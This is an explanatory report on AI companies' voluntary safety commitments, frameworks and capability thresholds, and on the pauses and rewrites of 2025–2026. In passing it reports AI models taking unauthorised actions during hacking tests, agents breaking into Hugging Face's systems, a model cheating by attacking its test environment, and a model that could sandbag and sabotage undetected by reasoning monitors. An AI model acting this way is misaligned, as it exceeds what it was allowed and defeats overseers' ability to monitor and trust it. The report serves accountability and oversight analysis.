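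The promise probably had the most effect on companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their frameworks within about a week of the Paris summit. They might have written something eventually, but the timing suggests that they published when they did because of the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so the promise to publish one required little of them.

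The eight companies without a proper framework have faced no penalty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none, and urged Mistral to publish a full framework. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) found that the number of companies with a proper framework was still twelve in September 2026.

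Publishing a safety framework was also the easiest part of the agreement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

The promise to explain changes is easier to check. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks to find changes to companies' commitments, then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. For 64% of the changes, the account did not properly identify what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not mention the change even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies failed to properly identify these more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%).

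Anthropic has done better than this since version 2.2 of its policy, publishing a marked-up text that shows every edit. xAI didn't explain any of its four revisions, which looks like a clear breach of what it signed at Seoul. The percentages are less certain than they look, since an AI model first classified the changes and Zhu individually reviewed only about a third of the results, but this doesn't affect the finding that xAI gave no explanations.

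The promise not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases has also become weaker. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Safety reports that came after the models

The White House signatories promised a report on each significant new model within the scope of the commitments, including the results of tests of its "fitness for deployment". Companies have several times released the model first:

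- OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its safety report on 8 August.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its report on 20 August. It had not signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had endorsed public reporting as good practice.

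None of these is clearly a breach, because neither text said when a report was due. Google could also argue that an experimental release was not yet a significant one. But people could not see the test results before using the model, and outsiders had no chance to object before the launch. They may have had reason to object to GPT-4o. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said that the company had rushed through its internal testing in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

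Companies were also slow to let governments test models before release. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give the country's new AI Safety Institute early access to their models. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. By the end of 2024, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues counted this as sharing information with government and found no other signatory that did so.

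### After the change of administration

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House commitments were not part of the order, and Wang and colleagues say they "were not undone". But the officials who had promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" were no longer in office, and they had never set up a way to monitor the companies.

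It is now unclear how many of the commitments still apply. California and the European Union have introduced rules on safety frameworks, so a company could argue that its promises on the issues those rules cover have expired. The commitments don't specify how much a law has to cover to end a promise, whether a state or foreign law counts, or who decides.

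## Have AI companies' own safety thresholds ever held back a model?

A company's own safety threshold has held back a model at least once, though only for a few weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of the training and release of GPT-6 Astra, partly because the model might have reached the highest level on the company's scale of hacking ability. In 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each came close to a threshold for biological weapons, they added safeguards and launched their models anyway. Anthropic held back models twice in 2026, but its written policy doesn't appear to have required either delay.

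| Case | Training | Release | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No known change | No known delay | Filters for weapons content, tighter security |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No known change | No known delay | Extra protection against biological misuse |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | No known change | No known delay | Extra protection against weapons misuse |
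| Anthropic's Mythos models, April to June 2026 | No known change | Selected partners only for about two months | Developed further before general release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some runs paused for two weeks, the largest for longer | Delayed, with the strongest hacking features restricted | Much stronger monitoring and isolation |
| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Next model delayed by at least six weeks | General release paused | Better misuse filters in development |

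### How a test leads to a safeguard

Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy to prevent catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. One example in the policy's announcement was terrorists using a model to create biological weapons (Anthropic, 2023).

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, among other things, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. For biology, the question was how much more the model would help a would-be attacker than those sources would.

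Anthropic promised to test for this every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The tests had to include a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of computing power, they should give a warning at 100. If Anthropic tested a model at 90 units and found nothing, the next test would come at 360 units and would give the warning well before the model became dangerous.

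If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to secure its weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and had to have strong measures against misuse in place before releasing it. Anthropic had promised to stop training or delay the launch if these protections weren't ready.

The tests were less exact in practice. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, it had left out some basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look further from the threshold than it is. In one subject, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin, and it said its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It judged that none of these lapses had created more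 than a minimal risk.

### Two levels at OpenAI, early warnings at Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches *High* needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

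For biology, a model counts as High if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies. The group then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

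Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses *Critical Capability Levels*. Despite the name, the first of these for weapons is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Google runs early-warning tests meant to go off before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, so the company has time to plan a response. It considers the requirements for protecting a model from theft separately from those for releasing it. Anthropic's original policy combined both kinds of requirements into a single numbered level.

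All three designs rely on somebody deciding that the safeguards are good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague". It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which would suit a model of any ability equally well. An outsider can learn almost nothing from it about which safeguards would fail.

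### Biological weapons in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its level-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model was over the biological threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content that might help someone make a weapon. It also tightened security, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

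Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In this case the commitment changed the product but is not known to have delayed it. Anthropic later wrote that the policy gave it a reason to develop better classifiers and that it introduced the safeguards "at reasonable costs".

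OpenAI and Google made similar decisions that summer. In June, OpenAI said its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, and treated it as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model to subscribers with extra safeguards while it continued to assess the danger.

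The companies' uncertainty was reasonable. By 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

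All three companies chose the more cautious reading, which counts in their favour. But each had its safeguards ready when it wanted to launch, so caution did not conflict much with launching. The policies may have worked as intended by making the companies prepare early, or the companies may have been willing to say that a model was near a threshold because they could already meet the requirements. If Anthropic's classifiers had been six months behind schedule in May 2025, its staff would have had to make the same uncertain judgement with a finished model ready to release, and nobody outside the company can know what they would have decided.

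### Mythos goes to partners first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic did not make models of this class generally available until June.

The delay affected release, not training. Anthropic also seems to have decided on it separately from the if-then commitments, because the formal thresholds in its policy concerned chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, not hacking. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, although the partners could use the model in the meantime. The news that a model was too dangerous for general release was also good publicity for its abilities.

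Anthropic's next slowdown followed three incidents, which it disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. In one, an outside company had set up the test wrongly, leaving the model with internet access. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic then stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own.

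For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and their teams stopped developing new features. By 1 September most of the training had resumed.

Before these disclosures, Anthropic argued that there was no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as it followed its safeguards. The incidents therefore interrupted training, which no threshold had done.

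### What did "Critical" require of OpenAI?

OpenAI had a similar accident that summer. During a hacking test, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the attack.

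A second problem came from the tests on Astra itself. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them, including the most severe kinds
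- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target after being given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra met the rules and could continue, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, but smaller ones continued. OpenAI had not yet revised the framework but planned to.

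The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The same post set out requirements for safeguards at this level, such as robustly preventing malicious users from developing attacks on important systems, and said that Astra's were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the alarm.

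OpenAI kept the promise in part. It held back its largest run, but it didn't stop development, and outsiders had no chance to examine the standard before OpenAI relied on it. It is hard for a halt to serve its purpose if the company writes the standard, decides that it has met it and announces both on the same day. OpenAI could argue that the instruction to halt applied only to a model that had definitely reached the threshold, and that by then it had specified the safeguards. On that reading, pausing parts of the work in early August was more than the framework required. But the framework also called for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI only forecast would become Critical.

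The threshold also doesn't account for all of the delay. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, and some of the new security would probably have followed from that alone. It is also unclear how long the launch was delayed. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. But OpenAI had not announced a launch date, and it was still declining to give one two days before the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

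### How safe was Astra when it came out?

In one set of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI had other filters behind them.

The company also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

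OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before acting, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote. When researchers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it told the model to try. But monitoring was one of the protections that justified the release, and it had become less reliable for a model that was much better at hacking.

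At first, OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. In November it released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model to help security teams find and repair flaws. The Critical rating therefore affected when OpenAI released its hacking models and who could use their full abilities, but it did not make the company stop building better ones.

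### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

Amodei announced several delays in an essay on 30 November 2026, and some news reports ran them together. They have different conditions for ending.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He did not say when this would happen or what score the classifiers must reach.

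Anthropic has also delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. During that time it intends to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The decision did not follow any particular security incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

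Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls, but employees could still use it in a limited way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had moved in the preceding months. The announcement didn't withdraw any model already on sale.

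The written policy permitted these delays but doesn't appear to have required them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular reports on risk. Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals, not hard commitments. In April, it had clarified that it was free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", taken to demonstrate the kind of law its chief executive wants.

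This makes the pause better evidence about Anthropic's current leaders than about its policy. They accepted a delay that they could apparently have avoided without breaking a rule, and they can also end it without breaking one.

### Did restraint cost the companies anything?

Amodei says that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. OpenAI says that securing its research systems in August brought "great cost and delays". It estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. The monitoring and the move of 150 engineers away from products are real expenses. But neither company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost by delaying a launch, and only the companies know what they would otherwise have launched, and when.

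Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the pause, less than two weeks after a stock offering that raised $81 billion. One day's price is weak evidence of how investors saw the pause, because they were also reacting to Amodei's proposals and other news. They may have thought that a serious accident would cost Anthropic far more than a six-week delay, or that a company that needs better safeguards must have a very strong model. The delay could reduce Anthropic's sales this winter and still make the company more valuable.

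The public pause may also help Anthropic, which sells itself on safety, with its critics. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

A delay can be real restraint even when it also benefits the company. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter also wanted to protect their reputations, and they still put off experiments. But a commercial benefit makes a delay weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because the company has another reason to accept it. The delays of summer 2026 were also easier to accept because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their training after accidents, so neither had to wait while the other continued at full speed.

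A more serious objection is that the companies themselves judge whether their models have crossed the thresholds. So far they have generally been cautious, adding safeguards when the evidence was unclear and, in OpenAI's case, declaring a model Critical when that was embarrassing as well as impressive. But they also decide when a safeguard is good enough, and every case that has ended has ended with a release. The longest known delay to general access was about two months.

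Anthropic's current pause could become a harder test. Amodei hopes it will encourage other companies to support a wider slowdown, but Johnson also reads the essay as a sign that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors pass it. If the classifiers still fall short in January and a rival has launched a stronger model, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping to its standard and protecting its market position.

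## Why did the companies rewrite their thresholds?

The companies rewrote their thresholds mainly because none of them wanted to stop while its competitors carried on. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI and Google had already made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did. Anthropic also kept changing its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Some of these changes fixed problems with the wording, but the most important one removed a lower threshold two weeks after the company said it was getting hard to show that its models hadn't crossed that threshold.

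### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic had loosened its 2023 policy in smaller ways before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it gave up the sixfold safety margin in its tests and extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It had recently fallen short of both rules, but it also argued that frequent deadlines made staff run tests often instead of improving them. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

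The promise to stop if safeguards weren't ready survived these changes, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains it.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic as its models improve | Mostly recommended to the whole industry |
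| If competitors are careless | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency" | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Plans for improving safety | Requirements attached to each safety level | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports on overall risk | No equivalent | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of those reports | No equivalent | Required if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information |

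The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, it recommends that a company whose AI can greatly speed up research should be able to stop even well-funded states from stealing that AI, but Anthropic itself promises only to complete ambitious security projects, monitor its own development work closely and report on the results. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, as Williams and Freund point out in their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

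Anthropic mainly offered risk reports in exchange. They cover public models and some unreleased ones, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic might decide that AI has become very dangerous but go ahead because its rivals are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

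The reports have been more candid than some critics expected. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report ran to 186 pages and disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself. The gap is also a problem for the new policy, since maintaining its existing protections against biological weapons is one of the few things Anthropic still promises regardless of what its competitors do.

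Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This strengthened the policy on paper, but by August the trust had not requested a review. In July Anthropic promised unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all ordinary staff as before. This weakened a check, because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much.

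The record on public goals is mixed. Anthropic finished one goal early, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which beat the best human attempts in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. But the company postponed a security project from May to September to work on other security improvements. In October it retired its goal for ensuring its models follow their published principles, partly because one of the planned checks had found nothing new. It lists all these changes publicly, and the main penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment.

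### When a competitor doesn't stop

The pause was conditional long before 2026. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote to the old policy. In 2023 it covered only extreme cases, such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

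Version 3.0 moved competitors from a footnote to an appendix. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- All its closest competitors can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own safety is worse than theirs.

It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

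The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within a few months of each other, and only one of the rivals has strong safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. If the careful rival has adopted the same appendix, it has no duty to delay either. Yet a promise to pause would be most useful in this kind of race.

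OpenAI added its own competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the rival. That last condition may require little, since a company with very few safeguards can still be more protective than a rival with none.

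OpenAI's clause starts with strict rules and lets the company lower them, as Anthropic's old policy did. Anthropic's current clause starts with weaker rules and requires stricter ones if the company is far ahead or its competitors are careful. OpenAI's clause is better for outsiders because the company has to announce that it is lowering its standards, while Anthropic's stricter rules may never apply.

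Google DeepMind took a similar position in its February 2025 framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

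### Three reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were too ambiguous to show that a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and no single company could achieve some safeguards the old policy would eventually have required.

The ambiguity was real, as Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory trial on biology shows. But the company had already found a way to handle it, by turning on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. In 2026 it complained that unclear results made a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. This explains why the thresholds failed to create agreement about the risks, but it isn't much of a reason for Anthropic to stop holding itself to them. The replacement threshold for AI research has been no clearer, and by July Anthropic admitted that it had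 "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic was mostly right about Washington, where politicians cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. However, Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that policies like its own had helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws require companies to publish safety frameworks, which is much less demanding than requiring them to pause. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation if it believed its own argument.

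Anthropic has since pushed harder for government action. In November Amodei proposed legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and noted that a White House accord supported putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. If government inaction was a reason to weaken the policy, the policy should be strengthened once the government acts. But it does not say that the old promise would return if Congress passed a law. The closest provision is a promise to match competitors if all of them are careful.

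Anthropic cited a scale of security levels from RAND, a research institute, to show that some safeguards were out of reach. The top level is meant to stop the most capable states even when a theft is their highest priority, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". But Anthropic's next step was the level below, which is demanding but less extreme. More importantly, a promise to pause only matters when the safeguards aren't ready, so the difficulty of building them is a good argument for keeping the promise, unless pausing would itself make the world less safe.

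Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, and I think it explains most of the rewrite, rather than any of the three official reasons.

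But according to the policy itself, "this situation has not yet arisen". Unlike the NIH with recombinant DNA, Anthropic relaxed its rules while expecting the risks to grow.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary could not get back the years they spent there.

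Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments.

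Both accounts are partly right. Anthropic withdrew the promise through its published procedure, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. In that respect, the change resembles Google's withdrawal of its weapons pledge more than its breach of the DeepMind terms. But Williams and Freund say that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. If Anthropic benefited from that belief, it bears some responsibility when people acted on it.

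The best defence of the change is that it was honest. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, mainly because it made the release of dangerous models more likely, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

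This assumes that the old rule was unworkable, which nobody had shown. The rule was untested because Anthropic had never needed to stop for lack of safeguards. Using the escape clause would also have had some value, because Anthropic would have had to argue publicly for regulation when it lowered its standards. Williams and Freund acknowledge that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and that a report admitting to high risk while the model goes on sale is unlikely to get the same reaction.

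They also mention a subtler argument for the change. If crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a halt, a company has a reason not to admit crossing it. Removing the penalty might make the company more truthful. The threshold for AI research soon provided some evidence on this.

### Four wordings of one threshold

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because every other danger might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for it. The company added a threshold for such AI in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025.

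| In force from | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: it dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to progress and not to researchers' productivity |
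| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely |

Anthropic's removal of the lower level is the clearest case of a company changing a threshold as its models approached it. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, without the lower level, on 24 February.

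Anthropic still had to do some of the work. It had already promised to write reports on the danger of sabotage for its strongest new models, and the risk reports now cover the same subject. A model able to do a junior researcher's job may not be dangerous, as Anthropic could argue, but that was just as true in March 2025, when the company kept this threshold and gave more detail on what it required.

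METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first of the new reports and found the evidence inadequate. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of other information, including its own tests.

The April change is easier to defend. Readers had noticed that "two years of progress in one" might mean either that AI progressed twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done. These are different, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of doubling the pace. Suppose computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at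 double the pace would make an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

The July version settled a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have cut the normal ninefold gain to threefold, but help from AI brought it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened (3 × 3 = 9), yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue.

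This is a reasonable position, but the timing is awkward. The new wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models. The report, which has a section on the new threshold, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

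METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. Measuring this was also getting harder, because the models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks.

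The July version of Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. Four months later, Anthropic applied that provision and determined that it had crossed the threshold, so if it reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed.

### Crossing it in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors record much of what happened. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR reported in a broader study that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for this increase as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold had already been crossed.

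On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

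Outsiders can't properly check the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to keep it from competitors, but the public has to rely on a forecast it can't see.

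The rewrite greatly reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under the 2025 policy, a model at the higher level would have needed security strong enough to keep out hostile states, and Anthropic would have had to stop if it couldn't provide this. The current policy only recommends such security to the industry, and requires Anthropic itself to carry out its existing plans and submit heavily redacted risk reports to outside review. The old rule might not have applied yet, though, since no released model had clearly crossed the threshold, and the escape clause might have let Anthropic continue anyway.

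Those plans also lagged behind the technology. In October, Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that most of the current goals should be complete by then. It declared the threshold met in November, but its target dates were 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development and July 2027 for a broad set of security improvements.

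The declaration supports the argument that companies are more truthful when the truth has milder consequences for them. Anthropic acted on a forecast, before it had to act because of its released models. But OpenAI declared Astra Critical under a framework that called for a halt, so a company may admit to crossing a threshold even when the consequences are serious. Anthropic also made its admission in a prospectus, where misleading investors can have legal consequences.

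The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, accused the company of abandoning its promise to pause and removing "key tripwires" for AI that improves itself. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that Anthropic warned the public about such AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute is right about the lower threshold and the pause, but its account is less fair because it omits that Anthropic kept a higher threshold and had just announced meeting it.

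*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which Tegmark signed along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" poorly describes the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length. It fits the November declaration better. Zinner found no separate announcement of the declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

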